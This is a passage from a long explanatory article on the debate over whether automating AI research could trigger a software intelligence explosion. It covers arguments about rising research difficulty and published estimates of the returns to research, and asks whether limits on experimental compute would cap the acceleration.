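The strong form of premise 1, that the models ignore increasing difficulty, is true of Solomonoff's model and few since. The milder form, that the models set the increase in difficulty too low, is no longer a separate premise. A critic who says a value of β is too low has to know roughly what the right value is, and can then argue for premise 3 directly.

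### Why AI research should get harder

The software engineer Steve Newman makes the plainest case for premise 2 in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* (2023). Researchers pick the easy improvements first. As a system becomes more finely tuned, each change takes more work and has less effect, because it has to avoid interfering with earlier optimizations. Larger models also cost more to experiment on. Intelligence much beyond the human level may also run into some limit of its own, as there are more facts to keep in mind and subtler connections between them.

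Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves had described a similar "complexity brake" in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that as scientists understand a natural system more deeply, they need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress. Their main example was the brain, because they expected that software with human-level intelligence would require a detailed scientific account of human cognition. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, whom they were criticizing, replied that the brain's initial design has to fit in the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes. The genome's size limits how complicated the design can be, but not how hard it is to find, since finding even a short program can take a very long search.

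Developers have since built AI that writes software and runs experiments without any such account of cognition, so the lack of one did not hold back AI as Allen and Greaves expected. Newman's version is more plausible because it attributes the slowdown to the complexity of the AI systems themselves and does not depend on neuroscience.

Yudkowsky's best reply to both is that there is no known reason why building minds should get sharply harder just above the human level. If researchers have progressed steadily up to that point, it would be a strange coincidence for the work to get so much harder as soon as AI joins them. Newman offers a possible explanation. Language models learn from what people have written, which probably can't take them far beyond human ability. This could make progress harder near the human level in particular, but only as long as developers have no other source of training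 data.

The slowdown of human science could have two explanations, with different consequences for AI. Yudkowsky reports that the number of scientific papers was growing exponentially while American productivity growth, on one measure, fell from 0.75 percent a year before the 1970s to 0.25 percent afterwards. He suspects that social factors dilute the average researcher's contribution about as fast as science can add researchers, but he also considers the possibility that earlier science was easier. If nature has become harder to investigate, AI researchers will face the same difficulty. If the trouble is bureaucracy, training time and poor communication, they may escape much of it, since copies of one AI need no separate training and Aschenbrenner expects them to share what they know far more easily than people do. Data on human researchers and their output mix both effects, so an estimate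 of β from such data may be too high for AI.

Yudkowsky's evidence against steeply rising difficulty comes from human evolution. He thinks that if each improvement had required exponentially more selection than the last, the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans should have taken ten times as long as the step from the ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not.

He also argues from energy. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's supply, and natural selection should divide that supply among the organs until an extra unit would do equal good in any of them. If better mental design had soon made extra brain tissue pointless, human brains would have stayed small. They instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, which suggests that each improvement in design along the way made further brain tissue more valuable.

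The evolutionary record is decent evidence that minds up to the human level were not exponentially hard for evolution to find. It is much weaker evidence about AI research, because evolution selected for survival and reproduction, by a method quite unlike engineering, and its record stops at the human level. Yudkowsky himself calls the comparison of evolutionary periods "incredibly oversimplified".

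### Whether better AI can keep up

Newman introduces premise 3 with a parable. A factory owner spends profits on research that makes the factory more efficient, and the higher profits fund more research, until the company manufactures everything on Earth. No real company has done this, because a dollar spent on research can return less than a dollar. In Newman's example, a firm with manufacturing costs of $10 million a year spends $5 million to develop a process that is 3 percent more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, so the firm needs more than 16 years to recover the money. Likewise, teachers teach future teachers and chips run the software that designs better chips, but neither feedback loop has led to runaway growth.

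Those cases show that a feedback loop can be weak, but not that this one is. Newman grants this, since he thinks superhuman AI might tip the balance either way. Yudkowsky offers a useful comparison with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each splitting uranium atom releases neutrons that can split others, and k is the average number of neutrons that one neutron leads to. As Enrico Fermi's team pulled out a control rod in stages, the neutron level rose each time and leveled off. After one more pull, k reached 1.0006, just past the threshold of 1, and the level doubled every two minutes until they shut the reactor down. Repeated leveling off was what one would expect to see even just before the threshold. Fermi could tell how near it was because he understood the physics, but nobody understands AI research well enough to do the same.

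Newman also observes that no recursive process in the Earth's history has ever spiraled completely out of control, because every one has met a limit. This is true, but fast takeoff depends on how far away the limit is, which we can't infer from the fact that one exists.

In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky responds to the claim that chip design is already recursive because the engineers use computers. He asks how much the next generation of chips would slow down if Intel's engineers had only computers from 1998, and how much it would speed up if they had sealed computers from 2018. He doesn't claim to know, but this is the right kind of test because it measures an elasticity, namely how much the pace of chip design responds to faster computers. Faster computers help engineers with only part of their work. If AI did the engineering as well, the same improvement in chips would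 increase nearly all of the labor, so the elasticity should be higher.

Chalmers argued directly that small gains in intelligence bring large gains in design ability. The difference between Alan Turing and an average person is modest compared with the range of possible minds, yet Turing produced the theory of the computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. So a 10 percent gain in intelligence might well lead to a successor more than 10 percent better.

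Chalmers's example of Turing shows how much ability matters at a fixed level of difficulty, but premise 3 is about what happens when ability and difficulty both rise. Turing worked in the 1930s, when the theory of computing barely existed and an exceptional mind could find its foundations. Yudkowsky describes, for comparison, a pessimistic scenario in which engineers build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann. It does much less interesting work than von Neumann did because the easy discoveries are gone, and millions of copies achieve little more than one.

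In 2013 Yudkowsky knew of nobody who had defended such a fizzle seriously and at length. The philosopher David Thorstad has since come close, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He disputes the claim that machine intelligence would keep accelerating until it was orders of magnitude beyond the human level, which he thinks needs much better evidence than its defenders have offered. He points to bottlenecks, physical limits, the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and the poor returns on computing power. In fields such as chess, Go and weather prediction, exponentially more computing has produced roughly linear improvements in performance.

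The last of these arguments depends on measuring chess strength in Elo points. Each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds. Better algorithms also changed the returns on computing power. Yudkowsky notes that the program Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov, and ran on about a fifth of the computing power.

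Thorstad's argument is stronger when he asks for evidence of *sustained* acceleration, since an example like Turing supports at most a few early rounds of self-improvement. But someone worried about fast takeoff may need only those rounds to make their case.

### What human history can show

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued that science already improves itself, since discoveries yield better instruments, methods and computers for making more discoveries. The resources devoted to science have grown exponentially, but in his reading its progress has been roughly linear. He attributed this to fields getting harder, larger communities being harder to coordinate, and newcomers having more to learn. He expected a self-improving AI to face similar obstacles.

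The standard reply is that science has never been able to improve the scientists themselves. Yudkowsky argues that people reinvested the gains from agriculture, science and computers in many things, but never in larger brains, faster neurons or better mental algorithms. An AI could reinvest in all of these. He also expects faster or better-designed minds to be worth more than additional minds of the same kind, just as no number of chimpanzees can do the work of one human researcher.

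This reply defeats the direct inference from "science didn't explode" to "AI won't", but the history is still relevant. Chollet's observation that enormous growth in effort produced only steady progress is evidence about how fast research gets harder, and that difficulty remains whoever does the research. It is unclear how strong this evidence is, because scientific progress has no natural unit for judging whether it is linear.

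Hanson predicted fast growth in the 2008 debate, though he is often remembered as the skeptic. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano on AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) summarizes Hanson's picture as a gradual revolution in which many people invent many things and each invention helps with the next, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railroads. Hanson based his forecast on the same kind of history, in which he saw long periods of steady growth and a few sudden transitions to a faster rate, at the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He thought another transition might come within a century or so. It would take a few years at most, and afterwards the economy would double every week to month.

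Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about the mechanism, and about whether one AI project could pull ahead of everyone else. Hanson expected AI to speed up the economy as a whole, with no single system contributing more than a small share. He also distrusted Yudkowsky's method. He argued that new abstractions are easy to invent, and that people should show an abstraction works on familiar cases before they apply it to a distant future where nobody can check it.

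Yudkowsky answered with the Lucas critique from economics. Economists had observed a stable trade-off between inflation and unemployment, but when governments tried to exploit it, people changed their expectations and the trade-off shifted. Similarly, a trend in chip speeds that held while humans did the research may break once the researchers are AIs running on those chips. He also complained that people who argue from historical comparisons choose whichever one suits them. Kurzweil extended the trend in computing, Hanson used economic transitions, and one online commenter chose "beliefs in coming of a new world", which have never come true.

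Both complaints are fair, and together they mean that a general survey of history can settle little. Hanson's demand for tested abstractions has a good answer today that it lacked in 2008. Economists have long applied increasing difficulty, λ and r to ordinary industries, where they can compare research effort with results.

Hanson also questioned whether AI's feedback is new. Earlier inventions opened up new ways to grow too, and humans have long extended their minds with writing, instruments and computers. On this view, AI research is a stronger case of a familiar kind of feedback. Jones's point that microscopes and DNA sequencers did not speed up American growth supports this view. Those tools took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest. An AI that could do the whole job would be different, but so far AI has also entered research one task at a time.

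## Estimates of the returns to AI research

The best-known evidence that research gets harder comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared how fast technologies improved with how much research went into them. They define research productivity as a technology's yearly percentage growth divided by the number of researchers working on it. If research productivity stayed constant, a fixed number of researchers would produce the same percentage gain every year. Their main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. That pace held for nearly half a century, but maintaining it by the end took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

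In the working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues (2017) report similar declines in other fields. Research productivity fell about 5 percent a year for corn, soybean, cotton and wheat yields, and at a similar rate for research that reduces deaths from cancer and heart disease. It fell at more than 85 percent of the companies they sampled, with an average decline of about 10 percent a year. For the American economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s while research productivity fell 41-fold. Economic productivity growth slowed by less than half, so most of the fall in research productivity comes from the increase in research effort.

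### Why chips have high returns anyway

These results confirm that research gets harder, but they do not show that r is below 1. When a technology improves at a steady rate, research productivity falls exactly as fast as the workforce grows. A large fall may only mean that people found the technology worth a lot of research, as Bloom and colleagues suggest happened with chips.

Transistor density grew about 35 percent a year, and the research effort behind it about 6.8 percent. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an r of about 5, which matches Jones's β of 0.2 for transistors. For the American economy, Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives an r of 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues' work and 0.25 from its own replication. Research productivity fell at similar rates in the two cases, but r is far above the threshold of 1 for chips and far below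 it for the economy.

Computer chips are the most famous example of ideas getting harder to find, yet their returns to research would support an explosion if chips could do all the research on new chips and nobody had to build factories. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites estimates of these returns of about 7 over the long run and 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though it warns that they may be somewhat too high. A critic who cites Bloom and colleagues against a software intelligence explosion therefore has to argue that AI software resembles the economy as a whole more than it resembles chips.

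### The dissent from company data

Some economists deny that ideas are getting harder to find. In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) argue that if companies' research productivity had been falling by 8 to 10 percent a year, managers should have noticed and cut research spending. Instead, American research spending, adjusted for inflation, kept growing.

Ando and colleagues used Census Bureau surveys of American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 to estimate how much a company's productivity rises with its accumulated research. This elasticity rose substantially over the period, and the return on an extra dollar of research doubled. In theory, companies invest until the return on research equals its cost, so a higher return implies that research has become more expensive in some way. Interest rates and the after-tax cost of research both fell, which leaves faster obsolescence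 as the explanation. On this account, companies have become better at finding useful ideas through research, but rivals' ideas displace them sooner. For example, VisiCalc, a spreadsheet program introduced in 1979, soon had more than 18 rivals, and Lotus replaced it as market leader after 1983.

This challenges the claim that companies' research has become less effective, but it has limited bearing on r. A company's return on research includes profit from customers it takes from other companies, so every company in an industry can earn a high return while the industry's technology advances slowly. Ando and colleagues themselves find that higher obsolescence reduces the contribution of research to productivity growth. The chip industry also weakens their puzzle about managers. Chipmakers expanded research for decades while research productivity fell, presumably because better chips kept getting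 more valuable.

The evidence from patents is similarly disputed. A study of 45 years of patenting by American companies found that patents per unit of research had risen, according to its abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduces in *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026). But a patent can represent a large or a trivial improvement, and Erdil and colleagues caution that changes in patent law affect the counts. Recursive self-improvement depends on how much better the software gets, regardless of how many ideas that takes. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

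### Estimating r from two growth rates

The division that gave 5 for chips is the standard way to estimate r. It relies on the steady-growth result described earlier. With g_A for the yearly growth rate of software efficiency and g_R for that of research effort, growing effort pushes the pace of progress up by λ·g_R a year and growing difficulty pushes it down by β·g_A. At a steady pace the two cancel:

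λ·g_R = β·g_A, so r = λ/β = g_A/g_R

This method is attractive because it doesn't require measuring λ and β separately, which is much harder. The growth rates must be logarithmic, which amounts to counting doublings.

If software efficiency triples every year, as one widely used estimate has it, it doubles 1.58 times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that the number of people at OpenAI grows about 2.3-fold a year, or 1.2 doublings. Using that headcount as the measure of research effort, r is 1.58 divided by 1.2, or about 1.3, which is above the threshold.

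The method can go badly wrong when growth isn't steady. Suppose λ and β are both 1 in some field, so the true r is 1, and research effort and efficiency have both doubled every four years for a long time. Then a boom begins and effort doubles every year. After two years, effort has doubled twice, but efficiency has risen only 1.75-fold, or about 0.8 doublings, because most of the new researchers have only just arrived. Dividing 0.8 by 2 gives an estimated r of 0.4 instead of 1.

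AI companies have been hiring very quickly since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so estimates that compare recent hiring with recent progress may be too low. Counting cumulative effort would avoid the error in the example, because total research since the field began also rises 1.75-fold. But that requires knowing how much research people did before the boom, and the calculation is less simple when λ is below 1.

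Research effort also has several components. Cunningham and colleagues average the growth of researchers, experimental compute and the inference compute used for research, weighting each by its share of spending. In an example from Tadepalli that leaves out inference compute, two-thirds of spending goes to computing, which grows 3.7-fold a year, and one-third to staff, whose numbers grow 2.3-fold, so total effort grows about 3.2-fold. If efficiency triples every year, r falls from 1.3 to just under 1.

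### The published estimates

Computer chess has the best data. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program that developers have updated constantly since 2013. The project records how much each update adds to the program's playing strength, and the researchers converted each gain into the extra computing time that would have produced it. They measured research effort by the number of tests the project ran on proposed changes. They estimated an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the estimate is only slightly more than one standard error below 1.

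They had only an average growth rate for each of four other kinds of software. They combined it with a count of the authors publishing in each field and broad initial assumptions about the parameters. The central estimates were 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles called SAT problems, and 1.1 for linear programming, a method of optimization. All four are above 1, but none is statistically distinguishable from 1.

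Epoch AI puts more weight on chess because the data are much better. That is statistically reasonable, but chess programs are not very similar to language models. Computer vision systems are more similar, but the estimate for computer vision rests on one data point. Erdil and colleagues also report that often no measure of research effort fits the data significantly better than an equation that ignores effort. In those cases, the data cannot show that more research speeds up progress, let alone by how much.

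Forethought's Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson started from these estimates and added a rough one for algorithms in general. The typical class of algorithm became 28 percent more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates grew about 7 percent a year, which suggests an r of 4. They then raised r by up to a factor of two to account for improvements that multiply together, such as better training combined with better prompting, and perhaps by another factor of two for gains in ability that efficiency figures don't measure. Their best guess for r was 1 to 4, which they lowered to the range of 0.5 to 2 mentioned earlier when they held hardware constant.

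Davidson and Thomas Houlden, in the later Forethought paper, made the adjustments one at a time. They started from computer vision.

| Adjustment | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for computer vision | none | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Techniques applied after the main training run, such as fine-tuning | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Computing for experiments stops growing | × about 0.75 | 3 |
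| The scale of available hardware stays fixed | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns decline by 2030 as software approaches its limits | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The central estimate is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three in either direction. As defined, this figure already includes a discount for the share of research that depends on computing. The median parameters imply a plain λ/β of 2.4, so the 1.2 is not directly comparable with the other estimates.

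The first row comes from comparing research effort with results, but the other rows are judgments, and changing one of them can move r across the threshold. For the doubling in the second row, small machine-learning experiments suggested a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden trust the experiments more but settle on 2. If everything else is unchanged, the final r is about 1.0 with a factor of 1.7 and 1.5 with a factor of 2.5.

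The factor of 9/16 is also doubtful. Epoch AI found that computer vision doubled in efficiency every 9 months, while OpenAI found a doubling time of 16 months using a method that held performance fixed. Davidson and Houlden attribute the gap to the growing scale of hardware. But OpenAI's data end in 2019 and Epoch AI's in 2022, so some of the difference may come from the years covered. Without this factor, the final r would be about 2.1.

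Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) measured research effort by the number of published papers. According to Tadepalli's compilation, they estimated an r of 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21, and 1.26 for computer vision, with a range of 0.73 to 2.09. The language-model estimate is the only one here whose whole range lies above 1. Tadepalli's own estimate, for the efficiency of running models, is 1.07.

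| Estimate | Software studied | Measure of research effort | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Stockfish chess program | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Forethought, Eth and Davidson | Several fields, with adjustments | Mostly numbers of researchers | none given | 1–4 |
| Forethought, Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | Number of researchers | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
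| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Published papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Published papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |

Tadepalli calculated the range for chess from the standard error. The rows are not independent, because both Forethought estimates build on Epoch AI's work and computer vision appears repeatedly. Four studies put r somewhere near 1, but their agreement is weaker evidence because several of them started from the same data.

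No study of software has found returns as low as the 0.25 to 0.32 estimated for the whole economy, so critics cannot simply apply that range to AI. Most of the central estimates in the table are above 1. The argument that r is below 1 depends heavily on what happens when computing stops growing, and discounting the estimates for computing's share of research could bring most of them below 1.

### How fast software efficiency grows

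The ratio's numerator is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of it that range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining | 3-fold |
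| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | All software improvements | 3.5-fold |
| Ho (2026) | All software improvements | 10-fold |

The estimates differ partly because the studies measure different things. Much recent progress has come from later stages of training, such as teaching models to reason through problems. A study of pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, leaves this progress out. Progress may also have sped up since the older data were collected. But the estimates in the last two rows are both presented as covering all progress, and they still differ greatly, since 3.5-fold a year is 1.8 doublings and 10-fold is 3.3.

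According to Tadepalli, Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of models with and without particular innovations. They could account for an efficiency gain of nearly 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold of it was independent of model size. The rest came from changes that help more as models get larger. There may be no single rate of progress, because the rate depends on how much computing power a developer has.

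Even the best-known estimate, that efficiency doubles about every eight months, is imprecise. Ho and colleagues based it on 231 language models, and the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months. If research effort doubled every year, r would be 0.84 at the slow end of that interval and 2.7 at the fast end. The uncertainty in this one input, even from a careful study, is enough to change the model's prediction from a fizzle to an explosion.

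The pretraining figures also leave out the cost of running models, which determines the size of an AI workforce. Prices measure this cost more directly. The price of getting a language model to reach a fixed score has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. These falls are far larger than the gains in software efficiency, because they also reflect better hardware, changes in pricing, and heavy spending on training to make small models perform like large ones. A second study by Gundlach and colleagues removed the effect of hardware and found gains of about 3.2-fold a year on a test of graduate-level science questions, with a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 6.8. The study covered only a small set of open models over a short period.

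Newer data would help, but AI companies rarely say how much computing power they use. Cunningham and colleagues consider the estimates of training compute for models since 2024 uncertain and ask companies to publish the figures.

### Whose research counts

Researchers can count people accurately enough for the denominator of the ratio, but it is unclear which people to include. Bloom and colleagues wanted the price of artificial light to be one of their cases, but they gave up because they could not say which research to count. Better electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all helped lower the price.

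The research behind progress in AI is hard to count because ideas spread between fields and organizations. Nearly all large language models use residual connections, shortcuts that let information skip over layers of the network, which became established in computer vision. A count of language papers or of OpenAI's staff would leave out the work behind that idea. The staff count would also leave out everything else OpenAI has learned from universities and competitors.

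The table shows how much the choice of headcount figure matters. The right-hand columns use the range Cunningham and colleagues report for headcounts at leading AI companies. The other column uses Tadepalli's figure for research and engineering staff across the whole sector, a workforce that grows by only about 23 percent a year.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | r if effort grows 1.23-fold (whole sector) | r if effort grows 2-fold (leading companies, low) | r if effort grows 3-fold (leading companies, high) |
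|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 4.4 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | 5.3 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | 6.1 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | 11 | 3.3 | 2.1 |

The estimates of r in the whole-sector column are surely too high, since most people in the sector do little to advance the leading models. But those in the leading-company columns are probably too low. When a field is new, a narrow count of its researchers starts from a small base and grows much faster than the wider body of research they draw on. If outside research still contributes a good deal, effort has grown more slowly than company headcounts, and r is higher.

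Other errors bias estimates of r in different directions. Company headcounts include salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers. New hires may also be less productive than existing staff, in which case headcounts exaggerate the growth of effort and make r look too low. Leaving out experimental compute makes r look too high when compute grows faster than staff, and leaving out the work that AI does has the same effect. Tadepalli could reasonably treat AI's share of research as small over the period studied, but that assumption becomes less accurate every month. If AI does more of the research and analysts count only people, they will mistake part of the extra effort for higher returns.

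Many calculations also use mismatched dates, dividing efficiency growth from 2012 to 2023 by staff growth since late 2022. If research effort grew more slowly in the earlier years, which seems likely, the mismatch makes the estimate of r too low. There is no way to add up all these errors to find out whether the true value is above or below 1.

### From past averages to automated research

Even if all these problems were solved, an exact measurement of r for the past ten years would describe a period in which researchers, data and computing grew together. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that r is lower when only some of these inputs grow, and that it must eventually drop below 1 as AI progress runs into computational and physical limits. The past average is therefore a poor guide to how long an acceleration would last, even if one began.

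Automation would also increase research effort far more abruptly than it has ever grown in the data. Davidson and Houlden imagine AI replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in thinking. A company whose staff grew 2.3-fold every year would need about eight years to expand that much. America's research effort grew only 23-fold over the roughly seven decades that Bloom and colleagues studied.

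The duplication penalty λ is unlikely to be the same for a sudden 900-fold increase as for ordinary hiring. It could be higher or lower, and a small difference would matter. Davidson and Houlden's median value for λ is 0.6, and lowering it to 0.5 with their other parameters unchanged reduces r from 1.2 to 1.0.

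## Compute and data as limits on better algorithms

In the last example, only the amount of thinking grows 900-fold. The AI researchers would have no more computers for their experiments than the human researchers had, and no more text to train models on. Critics raise three separate objections. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, some algorithms help only in very large training runs, and much of what people count as better algorithms may really be better data. Any one of these problems could prevent a software intelligence explosion, even if the other two did not.

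### How far AI labor can replace experiments

The Jones equation can include experimental compute if research effort combines it with labor. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, do this with a standard formula from economics. In the notation used so far:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

R = [γ E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

- E is experimental compute, and L is research labor, human and AI together.
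- γ (gamma) is the weight of compute in research, between 0 and 1.
- σ (sigma) is the substitution elasticity, which measures how easily labor can replace compute.

At σ = 1 the formula becomes R = E^γ L^(1−γ). The table shows the factor by which research effort grows if AI multiplies the labor while compute stays fixed. Both inputs start at 1, and γ is one-half.

| σ | Labor × 10 | Labor × 1,000 | Labor × 1,000,000 | Unlimited labor |
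|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | no limit |

If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling. A laboratory near the ceiling is like one with a fixed workforce, so any positive β makes its progress slow down, however high r is. If σ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but doubling labor less than doubles effort, and acceleration requires (1−γ)·r to exceed 1. If σ is above 1, enough labor eventually makes up for the shortage of computers, and acceleration again requires r to exceed 1.

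Even if research effort can rise at most M-fold, the feedback loop can still speed up progress temporarily. Once efficiency has grown G-fold, its growth rate is at most M^λ·G^(−β) times what it was before automation, so the old pace returns by the time G reaches M^r. The maximum gain before that point depends heavily on σ. With r = 1.2, efficiency grows at most 8-fold if σ is 0.71, and 64-fold if σ is 0.83.

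### Two readings of the same spending

Nobody has measured σ for AI research in an experiment. Whitfill and Wu inferred it from how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) responded to changes in the relative price of computing and staff between 2014 and 2024. If the price of staff relative to computing rises by 1 percent, a company that minimizes its research costs should increase its ratio of computing to staff by σ percent. A large σ means that the company can easily replace one with the other.

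The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from the business database PitchBook and computing prices from the rental rates of the chips each company probably used. They took wages from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from job postings and salary websites. For research compute, they divided estimates of each company's training compute by three, the ratio a news report had given for OpenAI in 2024.

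The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, depends on how the compute input is measured. With research compute itself as the input, σ was 2.58, so labor could easily replace compute. When the input was the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, meaning experiments close in size to its largest training runs, σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labor is useless without extra experiments.

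Both results come from the same shift in companies' spending from staff toward computing. The price of a unit of computing fell steeply during that shift, which suggests that companies were replacing labor with computing. But the leading models grew so fast that the cost of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. That companies spent a larger share on these experiments even as they got more expensive suggests that they could not do without them.

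| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe their alternative results as qualitatively similar, but the estimate of 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold, about one standard error below 1. Calculating compute prices differently is therefore enough to remove the evidence that labor can easily replace compute.

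The other column is no more reliable, because it assumes that research compute is always a third of training compute. Under that assumption, every company could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, so the input whose effect the method is supposed to measure doesn't vary. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio changed. They also say that it isn't obvious which version is right, that the data are unreliable, and that four companies is a very small sample. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and propose giving research teams random amounts of labor and compute, or at least asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

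### When compute takes two-thirds of the budget

The middle case, σ = 1, is the easiest to quantify. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, γ equals the share of research spending that goes to compute. Ho and Whitfill put this share at two-thirds, based on OpenAI's 2024 budget. Salaries of $700 million and research compute of $1 billion give 59 percent. Counting only research staff, but including their equity and a wider range of research costs, gives about 75 percent.

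Their growth rates, the same as in Tadepalli's example above, give an r of 0.96. But this r applies to a company that expands its staff and computers together. If AI multiplies only the labor, each doubling of labor raises research effort by a factor of 2^(1/3), or 26 percent. Three doublings of labor then have the same effect as one doubling of both labor and computers, so the effective r is a third of 0.96, or 0.32.

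The same correction lowers Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision. A software intelligence explosion would require an uncorrected r above 3, or above 2.4 if compute's share is 59 percent and above 4 if it is 75 percent. Forethought's simulation also holds experimental compute constant, but its median parameters in effect give compute a weight of one-half. A weight of two-thirds would lower its central estimate from 1.2 to 0.8.

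This is probably the critics' strongest quantitative argument, and it doesn't require a hard ceiling, but it does depend on σ being close to 1. The correction should be larger if σ is lower, because compute then matters more and more as AI labor becomes plentiful, and it shrinks over time if σ is higher. The argument also assumes that software progress doesn't change the number of possible experiments, which is the point defenders of an explosion dispute most.

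### Smaller, cheaper and better experiments

Tom Davidson calls the compute bottleneck the best objection to a software intelligence explosion. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2025), he answers critics who take their value of σ from other industries, where estimates for labor and capital run from about 0.45 to 0.87, with one estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing. Researchers at Epoch AI had argued that with a value like this, an explosion would end before efficiency rose tenfold, which is consistent with the 8-fold figure above.

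Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI. The studies typically cover changes in the ratio of labor to capital of about a factor of two, whereas automation could change it a thousandfold or more. They also usually measure effects over a short period. Given more time, companies reorganize to make use of plentiful labor, and AIs doing research might think fast enough to reorganize within days or weeks. The studies also measure the effect of a factory hiring more workers, not of its workers becoming smarter. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was a factor of six.

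With σ at 0.71, the estimates also imply that even an unlimited number of superhuman researchers could make progress only about six times as fast. Davidson finds any maximum below tenfold implausible, because such researchers could find much better ideas, design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, and learn from smaller models. These are good reasons to expect a higher maximum than manufacturing data suggest, but the threshold of ten is a judgment based on conversations with AI researchers.

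His most important reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given capability, so both inputs in the formula grow in proportion to A. Doubling both inputs doubles R whatever σ is, so the condition for an explosion no longer depends on σ and is again that r exceeds 1. Forethought points out that past algorithmic improvements did make experiments and training runs more efficient.

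Better algorithms can make up for limited compute only if researchers can keep learning from models of the same capability. Whitfill and Wu observe that better algorithms do not increase the number of *near-frontier* experiments, because they improve the leading models and the test models equally. The disagreement is therefore about whether small experiments can show what will work in the best models.

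Davidson points out in support that over the previous ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell. If these experiments had been a real bottleneck, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it didn't. A commenter on the essay adds that compute for AI experiments varied by about eight orders of magnitude over 13 years, and research labor by only three or four. If neither could replace the other, one of them should have become nearly worthless by now. This is a good argument against a low σ for raw compute, but it is much weaker if the true input is near-frontier experiments, because their number changed far less.

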